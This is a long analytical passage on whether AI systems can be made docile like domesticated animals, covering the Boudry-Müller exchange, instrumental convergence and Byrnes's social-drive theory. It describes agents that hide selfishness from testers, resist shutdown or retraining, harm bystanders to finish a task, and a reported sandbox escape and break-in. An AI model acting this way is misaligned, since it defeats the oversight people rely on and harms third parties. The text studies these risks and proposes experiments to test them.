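The argument that human selection makes AI docile applies only while people control how AI systems reproduce. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations, Boudry and Friederich would expect them to seek dominance and resist being switched off, much as Hendrycks predicts. They cannot rule out that this will happen through human error, a rogue actor, or in some way nobody has thought of. They illustrate it with a scenario from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which an army walls off a robot factory, lets millions of robots fight for control of it, and allows only the winners to reproduce.

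They add that an AI system that escaped human control might plan its own evolution rather than be shaped by blind selection. They acknowledge that this would make the outcome less Darwinian but not necessarily safer for people. Friederich was initially more worried about AI than Boudry. Writing the paper left him less worried about evolution but still concerned about other dangers, while Boudry came to take the evolutionary scenarios more seriously.

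Boudry concedes more in his later essay on the April 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. He finds it plausible that some AI systems will go feral eventually, and he supports measures against self-replicating ones. He still doesn't expect a catastrophe, because malware and antivirus software have been in an arms race for decades without either side winning for good, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. The comparison with malware is weaker than it looks, though. By his and Friederich's own account, most computer viruses do not mutate, so their record is little guide to programs that could evolve.

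Domestication can be reversed in animals and plants. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of those that have returned to the wild, notes that domestication often leaves organisms less able to thrive there, but that many have thrived anyway.

### The fox experiment

The best-known test of whether selection can remove aggression began in the Soviet Union at the end of the 1950s, when the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev set out to recreate domestication by selecting animals for tameness. *Being a Dog*, a review of how dogs became domesticated, explains that he used farmed silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox. According to *Human Social Evolution*, most of the first foxes responded to people with aggression, fear or both, but a few reacted to a gloved hand with more curiosity and less aggression. In each generation, Belyaev's team bred from roughly the tamest 10%. Several generations later, the foxes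 typically approached people willingly.

The experiment continued for about 60 years. The selected foxes also had much lower levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, so the change was physical as well as behavioral. *Selection for tameness modulates the expression of heme related genes* explains why the foxes are better evidence than a comparison of dogs with wolves. Dogs and wolves differ in their surroundings and experiences as well as their genes, whereas experimenters could control conditions on the fox farm.

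The same programme later included minks and rats. *A Principal Components Analysis and Functional Annotation of Differentially Expressed Genes* compares rats that experimenters selected for tameness with rats they selected for aggression. The comparison fits Boudry and Friederich's view well, because the process was similar in both lines and the outcome depended on the trait the breeders chose.

Later research has cast doubt on parts of the story because the founding foxes were not wild. *Fear and Foxes* reports that some of their ancestors came from Prince Edward Island in Canada, where breeders had valued foxes that could reproduce in captivity. *Human Social Evolution* says the foxes had already been in captivity for about 50 years, and *Being a Dog* describes more than 50 generations of selection for docility. It is therefore misleading to say that Belyaev tamed a wild animal in a few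 generations. Still, most of the founders were aggressive or fearful, so he had a lot of aggression left to breed out.

Many of the foxes also developed floppy ears, curly tails and shorter snouts. Researchers have often seen these changes as by-products of selection for tameness, part of a general "domestication syndrome". But *Fear and Foxes* calls the evidence for such a syndrome problematic, and *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* offers a rival explanation in its title. Neither objection undermines the evidence that the foxes' behaviour changed.

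The foxes have several limits as a model for AI agents. A fox's response to a gloved hand measures reactive aggression and reveals little about proactive aggression. Tameness may also be a matter of degree. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* reports that domestication usually changes how readily an animal shows a behaviour, without removing the behaviour. A tame fox might therefore still bite if provoked enough. Boudry similarly notes that livestock still fight to stay alive after thousands of years of breeding. Unlike foxes, AI systems have no wild ancestor whose instincts developers would need to overwrite, though language models learn from text written by people who have such instincts.

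The farm also gave aggressive foxes no advantage, because the breeders alone decided which foxes had cubs. The experiment shows that aggression can decline when breeders select against it, but it didn't test what would happen if aggressive foxes also had larger litters, which is closer to what Hendrycks fears for AI.

### How good the testers have to be

The simple selection model can represent this contest. With a 10% advantage, the selfish line shrinks once testers discard more than about 9.1% of it in each generation. More generally, if a selfish agent leaves 1 + a copies for each copy of an unselfish one, and testers discard a share d of the selfish copies, the odds of an agent being selfish are multiplied each generation by

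(1 + a)(1 − d)

The selfish line shrinks when this is less than 1, which means that d must be greater than a / (1 + a).

| Extra copies a selfish agent leaves | Share of selfish copies testers must discard |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 33.3% |
| 100% | 50% |
| 300% | 75% |

These targets are modest when the advantage is small, but the testers do not choose d directly. It is the share of agents they test multiplied by the chance that a test exposes a selfish one. If they test one agent in five and catch half of the selfish ones among those tested, d is 10%, which is just enough to hold back a 10% advantage. If they catch only a third, d is 6.7% and the selfish agents spread.

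If the testers also discard 5% of the unselfish agents by mistake, the share of selfish agents they have to discard rises to more than 13.6%, because 1.1 × (1 − d) now has to be less than 0.95. A test that discards both kinds at the same rate doesn't change the ratio of one to the other.

A high average catch rate is also not enough if some selfish agents are much harder to catch. Suppose that 1% of agents are selfish at first, and that one in ten of these behaves well whenever anyone tests it. Every generation, the testers check all the agents, discard half of the openly selfish ones and miss all of the hidden ones. At first they catch 45% of the selfish agents, nearly five times as many as they need to. The selfish share falls from 1% to about 0.2% in six generations. But by then most of the remaining selfish agents are hidden ones, whose numbers are still growing by 10% per generation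 relative to the unselfish. Testing therefore only delays a selfish majority, from about generation 48 to about generation 72.

This example assumes that an agent loses nothing by hiding its misbehaviour. In practice, it has to behave well whenever it might be under test, so it gives up some of what it gains by misbehaving. If hiding reduces its copies by more than 9.1%, the hidden line shrinks too. Testers can therefore make progress even against agents they never catch, by testing often and unpredictably enough that these agents have to behave well most of the time.

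Belyaev had none of these problems, because a fox has no reason to act tame in front of a gloved hand and aggressive elsewhere. Whether AI developers are in the same position depends on what their tests can detect, which became one of the main points in dispute in 2026.

### The exchange with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry raised objections to Boudry and Friederich in their paper on evolvable AI. Boudry answered in Quillette in May and then in a short commentary in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), where Müller and colleagues replied on 2 July. Everyone involved agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but Boudry argues that Müller and colleagues overstate how close it is.

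One of their objections is that Boudry and Friederich assume centralised control, although hobbyists, competitors and criminals all influence which versions of a published model spread. In a passage Boudry quotes, they write that this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that this is how most people have practised husbandry. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced medieval crops and dog breeds without a central plan, often without intending to. They bred in different directions because they wanted different things. He thinks selection by people with different aims would likewise make AI systems less likely to converge on selfishness.

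Boudry is right that selection by many people is not blind, but his own remarks on fighting dogs show that it isn't necessarily safe. Selectors who want different things can also favour the same side effect. A hospital and an advertising firm may choose agents for unrelated reasons, yet both may keep the one that is hardest to remove. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry give the example of cannabis, which people bred for higher THC content, and ask who was controlling whom. Boudry calls this a familiar worry about addiction rather than evidence of selfish plants. He seems correct, but a population of AI systems that exploits human weaknesses would be a problem under either description. Müller and colleagues did not return to the point in July.

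Their second objection is that developers, unlike farmers, select for cognitive ability, which could weaken their control. Boudry answers that people have selected chess computers for cognitive ability for decades, and the programs now easily beat every grandmaster but are no harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance has to come either from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

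Chess programs are a poor test because they can only play chess. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that such a program lacks situational awareness, meaning any conception of what it is, how people trained it, or how it affects the world. Animal breeding is not a precedent for what developers are doing either, because *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* reports that the cognitive capacities of domesticated animals have changed only marginally from those of their ancestors. Boudry's list of causes also seems too short. The agents in Gathering, the apple-collecting game, learned to attack each other without being programmed to and without selection over generations. Their behaviour falls well short of a desire for dominance, but it shows that aggression has other sources. Boudry has shown that intelligence does not entail a wish to escape, but he has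 not answered the objection that more intelligent systems would be harder to control if they acquired that wish in some other way.

### Testing and deception

In their July reply, Müller and colleagues emphasise the limits of testing more, arguing that evaluators can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour. Boudry concedes in his rejoinder, *What Does AI Want?*, that this is probably true and "not without risk". He adds that the same was true of all breeding until recently. People bred dogs for millennia, for example, without knowing anything about genes.

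The comparison with dogs is less reassuring when failures are rare and serious. A bad-tempered dog shows its temper fairly often, and one bite does limited harm. Suppose an AI system fails disastrously in one task out of 10,000. Evaluators who give it 1,000 representative tasks have about a 90% chance of seeing no failure, but if people then use it for a million tasks, they should expect about 100 failures. Evaluators would need to prevent these failures rather than learn from them as dog breeders could. So Boudry has conceded the premise here, and the precedent of dog breeding does not remove the concern.

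An intelligent agent might also hide its selfishness from the people selecting it, which would make testing harder still. Boudry and Friederich had anticipated this objection. They agreed that a selfish agent with situational awareness would probably try, but argued that the objection is circular if it is meant to explain how agents become selfish, because an agent must already be selfish to have anything to hide. For deception to count as Darwinian, they wrote, each generation would have to be a little more selfish than the last without developers noticing and selecting against it.

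They are right that concealment cannot explain where selfishness first came from. It can explain why selfishness survives testing once something else has produced it, and in the example with hidden agents, one agent in a thousand was enough to start with. Boudry also argues that apparent deception in today's language models mostly reflects their ability to continue a story, a claim that needs separate evidence from training experiments. He says companies retrain models that misbehave, and models have scored better over time on tests of alignment (roughly, whether they behave as people intend), which supports his view that developers are selecting for good behaviour. But better scores, like the fall in the number of agents caught by testers in the model, could mean either fewer bad agents or better-hidden ones.

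Müller and colleagues respond that deception, whether it evolved or came from training, could give AI systems leverage over people and help them replicate without permission, and that uncontrolled evolution could begin from there. This is a fair answer to the charge of circularity, because their argument no longer relies on evolution to produce the first deceptive system. It also makes their case less evolutionary, since the crucial first step would come from training.

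The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that the principle tends to ignore the harm done by forgoing a technology. For example, several countries suspended AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine over fears of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He accepts that an exception may be justified when the potential harm is truly catastrophic and irreversible, so the remaining dispute is largely about how likely such harm is.

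### Whether people breed the Darwin Gödel Machine

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry disagree with Boudry most concretely about the Darwin Gödel Machine. They think it is a step towards an ecosystem scenario, and Boudry replies that it is an ordinary case of breeding.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that starts with one coding agent and builds up an archive of its descendants. Each agent is made up of a language model, which never changes, and code that gives the model tools and a way of working. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, and it is more likely to pick agents that score high on a coding test or have few children so far. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to create a child. The system then tests the child and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still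 edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on a version of SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix faults in real software, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were practical, such as finer control over editing files and making several attempts at a problem before choosing the best.

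Boudry's reading fits the published system. People chose the tests, and the tests largely determined which agents had offspring. The agents could not change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Everything ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can affect. One rule resembles natural selection, although people wrote it and could have chosen a different one. A child that has lost the ability to modify code does not enter the archive, whereas a poor score never removes an agent from it.

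Human selection did not necessarily make these agents safe, because the scores that decided which agents reproduced measured coding ability rather than docility. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour in their agents, but they warn that the loop could amplify unwanted behaviour over successive generations if the tests fail to capture properties such as safety. The system is therefore a clear case of domestication, but it provides only weak evidence that domestication works as a safeguard.

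Some other systems give the agents more control. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that two of them, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. In terms of Darwinian spaces, this changes the source of variation but leaves open who does the selecting. Zhang and colleagues also raise the possibility of letting the tasks evolve along with the agents. That would matter more, because the tasks determine success. If the agents could influence those tasks without people checking them, Boudry's reply would no longer apply. Rana and Singh propose that regulators assess the system around a model as well as the model itself. This example supports their proposal, since inspecting only the unchanging language model would have missed everything that evolved.

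### Whether AI systems have interests of their own

In his rejoinder, Boudry goes further and argues that present AI systems have no interests to be selfish about. An evolved creature's goals, he says, persist from one situation to the next and belong to a self that the creature tries to preserve. A program's goals are narrow targets that someone has given it, and a language model does nothing unless someone prompts it.

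He connects this with a biological account of deception. A moth whose wing pattern fools predators doesn't know it is deceiving them, but the genes behind the pattern become more common when the deception works. In that sense the genes have a stake in the outcome. Boudry argues that a language model in use has no such stake, because its future spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

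Boudry quotes the technology researcher Eric Drexler, who reached similar conclusions independently. Drexler writes that selection in machine learning acts on parameters (a model's internal numbers), architectures and training procedures, rather than on whole systems that struggle to survive. He adds that a single AI product may consist of dozens of specialised models that start up for a brief task and then shut down, so no lasting entity has its survival at stake.

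Drexler's first point supports Boudry less than it appears to. Selection in biology doesn't preserve whole moths either, and Boudry himself locates the moth's interest in its genes. A model's parameters could play a role similar to that of genes. If a misleading answer earns a higher reward, training adjusts the parameters to make similar answers more likely. The tendency to mislead then persists because it succeeded, which is close to the feedback that Boudry says is missing. But that tendency would serve whatever the reward function scores, not the model's survival, so it is still far from an instinct for self-preservation.

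Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, agrees that language models have no final goal of their own, and says their users' goals pass through them like water through a river. He argues that control could still shift to AI systems, because the companies that own them protect them from interference, improve them and acquire computing power for them, much as a system with a drive to survive would try to do for itself. Estep doesn't measure how far this has gone, but if he is right, AI systems' lack of interests would not by itself keep people in charge.

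Boudry's picture of a program waiting for input also fits chatbots better than agents. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. An agent on such a task takes many steps without further instructions. Being switched off or running out of computing power would stop it from finishing, so it could have a reason to avoid both even if it cared only about the task. Boudry and Friederich's paper sets this argument aside as a separate topic, and Boudry has since called it weak and speculative.

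Readers of his rejoinder objected that an incident in July 2026 had already made it less speculative. OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox during a test of hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One reader described this as functional self-preservation. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. If so, the incident is not evidence that they wanted to survive. But they did harm another party in pursuit of a goal, which is proactive aggression in the broad sense that requires no intent. They did this without any interests of the kind Boudry describes.

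An experiment could help separate the two kinds of self-interest. Researchers could give an agent a long task and tell it that they will shut it down, before it finishes in some runs and afterwards in others. If the agent resists only when the shutdown would interrupt its work, it is protecting the task. If it also resists being shut down after the work is done, across many different tasks, Boudry's claim that it has no stake in its own survival would be much harder to defend.

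## The case that a learning agent is callous unless it is given social drives

An agent can resist shutdown just to finish its task, without having a drive to survive or being shaped by evolution. Some AI researchers expect most capable learning agents to behave like this. They expect such agents to protect themselves and gather money or computing power, because doing so helps with almost any task, and to treat people as tools or obstacles unless their designers give them a reason not to. If these researchers are right, ordinary learning can produce much the same behaviour as would the desire for dominance that Boudry traces to programming or blind selection.

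"Callous" here means indifferent to other people's welfare, except where it affects the agent's own goals. A callous agent need not be cruel, because it gains nothing from hurting people as such. It may stay polite and helpful while that serves its goals.

### Instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves and acquire resources as intermediate steps toward those goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this instrumental convergence. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

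Suppose an agent translates 50 documents a day and wants to translate as many as possible in 30 days. Its owner plans to switch it off after 10 days, when it will have finished 500. If it could prevent the shutdown by working on that for the first two days, it would finish 1,400 in the remaining 28. The same would be true if it sorted photographs of galaxies at that rate. But if the agent cared only about today's total, it would have no reason to prevent the shutdown, because spending today on that would mean translating 50 fewer documents.

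In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that instrumental convergence comes from preferences about the future, especially weeks or months ahead, because investments in power or safety then have time to pay off. He doesn't think developers can solve the problem by building agents without such preferences, because those agents would get little done and a less careful company would soon overtake their makers. But he also rejects the idea that a powerful agent must care only about future outcomes.

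An agent that plans ahead also has a reason to protect its goals. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes points out that an agent that wants to cure cancer has a reason to keep wanting that until cancer is cured. It would therefore resist retraining for the same reason it would resist shutdown. People are much more relaxed about their values changing, and often see it as growing up.

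Instrumental convergence gives an agent a motive to gain control, but the motive may be too weak to act on. If the translating agent tries to block the shutdown and fails, its owner might switch it off before it has translated anything. In that case, it should try only if its chance of success is above 500/1,400, or about 36%. Below that, it does better by working quietly, or by translating so well that the owner changes his mind. The agent is callous because its calculation leaves out the harm to the owner, but it may still look harmless while it is weak.

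### Where Byrnes thinks kindness comes from

People also plan ahead and want resources, yet most aren't ruthless most of the time. Byrnes begins his explanation with the claim that the cortex learns nearly everything from scratch during a person's life, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain a reward function that evolved. This function makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. He argues that it is also the ultimate source of every other human desire, including for friendship and justice.

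One of Byrnes's reasons comes from MuZero, a program that learns games by reinforcement learning. If programmers set its reward to always be zero, it would make random moves forever and never start fighting for justice. Another comes from rodents, in which researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting and sociability. Byrnes expects the same to be true of humans.

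He then applies this to a hypothetical "brain-like AGI", an artificial general intelligence that learns roughly as the brain does and can do any intellectual work people can. Its programmers can write any reward function they like. If the function rewards only finished work or profit, the agent will learn a great deal about people, because people affect its work, but it will have no reason to care what happens to them.

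Byrnes argued that putting other agents in the training environment wouldn't be enough to make an agent care about them. People grow up around pocket calculators and learn to use and repair them without becoming fond of them. AlphaZero spent its whole training playing against an opponent and never developed any kindness towards it. A critic objected that AlphaZero's games are zero-sum, meaning one side can gain only what the other loses, and that agents that could benefit from each other would learn to accommodate each other. Byrnes replied that this would still be self-interest, and compared it to the way craft brewers treat their yeast. The peaceful agents in Gathering fit his reply, since they had little to gain from shooting each other.

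Byrnes disagrees with evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think evolution built specialised abilities into the cortex. Byrnes's conclusion about AI doesn't depend on who is right. If some of our kindness comes from inherited structure in the cortex, an AI would lack that structure too, and its designers would have even more to supply. A more serious objection is that a learner with no social drives might come to care about others through experience.

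### Approval reward

Byrnes thinks the human reward function contains at least two drives that make people considerate. Sympathy reward makes another person's pleasure feel good and their suffering feel bad. Approval reward makes you feel good when someone paying attention to you feels good, and bad when they feel bad, so you want them to like you and what you are doing.

Approval reward then generalises to situations where the other person is absent and you only imagine their reaction. Byrnes believes this happens thousands of times a day in most people, and that it explains why they take pride in following rules when nobody is watching and how they stick to long plans. In Byrnes's view, someone who gives up pleasures for three months to save for a car starts being rewarded immediately, because saving makes them proud.

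A programmer can't get this effect just by rewarding good behaviour. If someone secretly presses a reward button whenever they notice a robot following the rules, Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want to be noticed following them, and it could still break them in private. Reward functions for AI agents almost always depend on what the agent does and what happens as a result, and he calls these "behaviourist". Approval reward is different because it depends partly on the agent's thoughts. A person can feel ashamed of a plan they have never mentioned to anyone, because their own brain has access to it.

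Byrnes concludes that agents trained by reinforcement learning will lack approval reward unless programmers deliberately write it in, and nobody yet knows how to do that. His account of the brain circuit behind it is a hypothesis, and he says the details remain unsettled even in humans. The drive also has unpleasant effects, such as status-seeking, dodging blame and shunning people who break norms. It makes people care about the opinion of those they admire, so an agent that had it could still do terrible things if it admired the wrong people.

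This argument applies less clearly to language models. Byrnes thinks their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating human writing, and the people who wrote it had approval reward. He agrees that today's models behave to some extent as if they had it too. He takes no position on whether this will last as models become more capable, partly because he doesn't expect language models to develop into AGI. If he is wrong about that, the question he leaves open is the most important one. His reasoning suggests that the risk grows as developers rely more on reinforcement learning for tasks and less on imitation.

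### A household robot with and without a social drive

Suppose a household robot finishes one chore every ten minutes and gets one point for each. A small girl is sitting in front of the dishwasher and will wander off in ten minutes. The robot has nothing else to do until then.

If the robot waits, it loses one point. If it drags her aside, which takes one minute, it loses 0.1 points and she cries for four minutes. If it carries her to her bedroom and shuts the door, which takes two minutes, it loses 0.2 points and she cries for ten minutes where it can't hear her.

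A robot rewarded only for doing chores drags a woman aside when she is in its way. This is proactive aggression, even though the robot bears her no ill will and would move a chair in the same way.

The robot's designers might therefore add a distress term that subtracts half a point for each minute of crying it hears. The table shows how many points the robot would lose by each action. The last column assumes a detector that registers all the crying in the house.

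| Action | Chores only | Chores and crying it hears | Chores and all crying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Drag her aside | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Shut her in the bedroom | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5.2 |

With the ordinary microphone, the robot now shuts her in the bedroom, and she cries for longer than before. The designers wanted the robot to care about her distress, but they gave it a reason to avoid hearing her cry.

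*Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* recounts a dispute between Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s. Yudkowsky raised the same problem on a larger scale by asking what would happen if a superintelligent AI had a built-in desire for smiling human faces and counted a tiny picture of a smiley as one. He thought it might fill the galaxy with such pictures. A system that intelligent would probably know that nobody wanted this, but the knowledge would change its behaviour only if it also wanted to do what its designers meant.

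With a perfect detector, the robot waits in this case. If the girl were going to sit there for half an hour, the robot would lose three points by waiting and 2.1 by dragging her, so it would again choose to drag her. The designers could raise the penalty to two points per minute. But then the robot would lose ten points if a vaccination made her cry for five minutes, and it could avoid that by hiding the car keys so that she missed the appointment. (A robot that looked further ahead might count the distress of the illness the vaccine prevents.) Whatever the penalty, the robot would also score well by giving her a sedative.

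Byrnes similarly worries that sympathy reward alone might lead a very capable AI to drug everyone into constant bliss. He hopes that approval reward would counteract this by making the AI respect what people want, though he is unsure how to balance the two rewards. He also worries that the AI might feel sympathy for too few beings and ignore some people's suffering, or for too many and spend its time looking after teddy bears.

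The parents could instead punish the robot by taking away five points whenever they see it drag the child. If they see a fraction p of these incidents, the robot loses 0.1 + 5p points on average each time it drags her. That is more than it loses by waiting only if p is above 0.18, so they would have to see about one incident in five. This assumes the robot can't tell when they are watching. If it can, it will learn to wait when they are there and drag her when they are out, much as Byrnes expects of the robot with the reward button. Approval reward would help because it would penalize the plan itself, whether or not anyone saw the robot carry it out.

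### Evolving the drives instead of writing them

Since evolution gave humans their social drives, developers could try to give agents similar drives by evolving them in a social environment. Evolution would shape the reward function, and each agent would learn under it during its lifetime. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) argue that simulations of this kind are the path to human-like AI. They also point out that evolution aligns the reward function with fitness slowly, and that as the agents evolve, their environment changes and so does what counts as fitness. The reward function can therefore fall out of date, and a drive that once made agents cooperate might no longer do so.

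The drives would also depend on who was in the simulation. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) skip the evolutionary search and write a reward function modelled on inclusive fitness, the biological measure that counts relatives' reproduction as well as one's own. Each agent has a genotype, and its reward takes account of other agents that share its genes. They study these agents in network games based on the prisoner's dilemma. The reward is a real social drive, but it would give the agents no reason to care about people, who share none of their genes. Hamilton's rule poses the same problem for Hendrycks, though there it concerns the process of selection rather than the agent's motives.

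Byrnes doubts that developers will evolve social drives, mainly because of the computing time required. He suggests in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* (revised January 2026) that a brain-like AGI might get the equivalent of 20 years' experience from a week of computing. Evolving 100 such agents for 1,000 generations would take 100,000 weeks, or about 1,900 years, on a single machine. Developers could run many machines at once and use shorter lifetimes, but programmers can already write a workable reward function without evolution. Byrnes also thinks people may write a better one than evolution would if they understand what they are writing.

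In designing an agent, Byrnes would omit or weaken the drives behind schadenfreude, rage, lust for power and teenage rebellion. He thinks the circuits for compassion can be separated from those for picking fights, but that some good and bad drives may be inseparable. He also expects competitive pressure to replace generous agents with ruthless ones, which could undo this work. His explanation of how agents become callous doesn't rely on evolution, but he needs something like Hendrycks's argument to explain why they might stay callous after someone finds a remedy.

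### Why Yudkowsky thinks a loving family would not be enough

Byrnes argues that raising an AI in a loving human family, as many people suggest, would not be enough to solve this problem. Wolves and chimpanzees raised from birth with affection and firm rules sometimes maul people anyway. Belyaev's foxes also support this argument, since their tameness came from breeding rather than upbringing.

Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of this answer in a 2008 blog post, *Detached Lever Fallacy*, which Byrnes quotes at length. The name comes from a science-fiction story in which the heroes remove the lever that lets an alien ship pass through asteroids and install it on their own ship, where it works. In reality it would do nothing, because the machinery it controlled would still be on the alien ship. Yudkowsky compares a kind upbringing to the lever, because it affects a child by acting on machinery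 that natural selection built over millions of years.

Yudkowsky supports this with a point from biology. Some animals grow a thick coat only in cold weather. The cold triggers the coat only because these animals have genes for detecting cold and responding to it, so they need more genetic machinery than animals whose coats are always thick. In the same way, a mind that becomes kind when people treat it kindly needs more design than a mind that is kind regardless. He concludes that developers who know how to build a conditionally kind mind might as well build one that is always kind.

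Yudkowsky thinks an AI would not become a sullen teenager just because people denied it something, since resentment is a human response that someone would have to build in. He is probably right that human-style resentment would not appear by accident in a system with no human influences. But harmful behaviour can appear without anyone programming it, as it did in Gathering, so an AI without built-in resentment could still go through an aggressive phase. That phase would have a different cause from a child's and might follow a quite different course.

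Yudkowsky and Nate Soares repeat the argument in *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They give the example of the Soviet attempt to produce a selfless "New Soviet Man", which failed because human nature was less malleable than the planners had hoped. They think an AI would respond differently from a person, and they see no reason to expect its response to be better. The Soviet example shows that upbringing has limits in humans. It is weaker evidence about AI, because developers can adjust every number in a neural network, which no government could do to its citizens' brains.

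Byrnes adds that parents often shape a child's behaviour while the child lives at home, but children who later move to a distant city may find that other habits suit them better. A brain-like AGI would likewise keep learning after it left its developers, so in the long run its behaviour would depend mostly on its reward function and the real world. He calls this a starting point rather than the whole truth, because people who grow up in different cultures do differ in their ideas of a good life, and children raised in terrible Romanian orphanages suffered lasting harm. An AI might also do something irreversible, or rewrite itself to preserve its early desires, before later experience changed them.

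### The case for raising AI like a child

Alan Turing proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that people write a program that imitates a child's mind and then educate it, instead of writing one that imitates an adult's. He hoped a child's brain contained so little mechanism, and so many blank sheets, that a program imitating it would be fairly easy to write. He didn't expect the first attempt to succeed, and he compared the search for a good child machine to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection.

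Turing was trying to make machines intelligent, not kind. He thought that an adult mind is shaped by its initial state as well as by education and other experience, but unlike Yudkowsky, he thought the initial state could be simple. The success of machine learning largely supports his view for intelligence, since modern systems start with a fairly general learning procedure and get most of their abilities from training. That gives some reason to wonder whether the same could be true of values.

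Stinson's *Raising an AI Teenager* connects this hope with Ted Chiang's story "The Lifecycle of Software Objects", in which caretakers raise digital creatures from birth to adolescence. In such a world, how best to engineer an AI becomes a question about parenting. As fiction, the story can't show that parenting would work, and Yudkowsky would ask who gave the creatures minds that respond to parenting.

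More careful proposals combine upbringing with built-in drives. Byrnes describes a 2017 paper by Jilk and colleagues, who would first work out how human social instincts function, then install them in an AGI and raise it in a loving family. Byrnes thinks the upbringing would probably work but may be impractical. If it required 5,000 hours of live conversation, it would take about 30 weeks, whereas the AGI in his example gains 20 years' experience in one week. Companies that skipped the upbringing would therefore have a large advantage. He suggests that an AGI might instead learn mostly from videos of people, which developers could speed up and label to show which people deserve admiration.

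Jacob Cannell, who writes about brain-inspired AI, has proposed raising agents in closed simulations and testing them there for altruism. An agent that doesn't know it is in a simulation has no reason to fake altruism for the people outside. Developers could also raise many agents under different conditions and keep the ones that treated others best, which would be a form of domestication. But the agents might have treated others well because their neighbours could retaliate, and nobody would know how they would behave in the real world once they were much more powerful than the people around them.

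*Morality as Cooperation Part I* goes further and suggests that morality emerges when agents with different goals have to live together, rather than being a quirk of primate evolution, and that AI agents might therefore arrive at similar values by dealing with each other and with people. This is partly plausible, because many moral rules do help people with conflicting aims get along. But such rules rest on reciprocity, which Hendrycks argues may not protect people once they have little to offer.

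The strongest version of the case concerns language models. Upbringing has no effect on a mind without the machinery to respond to it, but a model that learns to predict billions of human sentences may have to learn some of that machinery. To continue a story about an insulted child, it has to represent how insulted children respond. Its training text could then do for it what evolution and upbringing together do for us. A reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested training a model on children's literature before more complicated material, though he hadn't tested the idea.

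Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that imitates a drunk person does not become drunk. This is a fair warning that imitation alone doesn't prove a model has the feelings or motives it imitates. But an actor playing a drunk stops when the play is over. A model that kept treating people considerately in every situation, even when it had a lot to gain by not doing so, would have a considerate disposition in the sense that matters for safety, whatever was going on inside it. So the reply depends on whether the imitation breaks down under pressure, and research on how models take up and drop personas is more relevant to that than any analogy.

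### Evidence that would separate the two views

Good behaviour during training can't settle the dispute, because both sides expect an agent to behave well while someone rewards it for doing so. *The challenges of bringing up AIs* warns that an AI that behaves like a well-brought-up child may only have learned to conceal what it is doing. Such an AI might also have formed the wrong idea of what counts as a human or as suffering, because its teachers thought these too obvious to explain.

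A better test would vary the reward function and the agents' early companions separately. Researchers could train four groups of agents in a simulated village. Two groups would get points only for gathering food, while the other two would also lose points when a companion was in distress. In each pair, one group would train among companions who share and the other among companions who steal. The researchers would then move every agent to a place where food is scarce and its new companions are too weak to retaliate, and let it keep learning.

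If Byrnes is right, the agents that get points only for food will end up exploiting their companions however they were raised. A kind upbringing should make a lasting difference mainly to the agents that also lose points when their companions are distressed. It would be strong evidence against his view if food-only agents with a kind upbringing stayed kind after plenty of time to discover that exploiting their companions earns more points. They need that time because an agent may keep an old habit for a while simply because it hasn't tried anything else.

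With language models, researchers could start from a model that treats people considerately and continue training it by reinforcement learning on tasks unrelated to how it treats them. They would test successive checkpoints in situations where harming a third party would help with the task. If the model became steadily more willing to do harm, that would suggest that its consideration was superficial imitation, which weakens when training rewards only results. If it remained considerate through long training of this kind, the comparison between training data and upbringing would be much more convincing. The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 doesn't settle the question, because one incident isn't enough to determine which part of their training was responsible.

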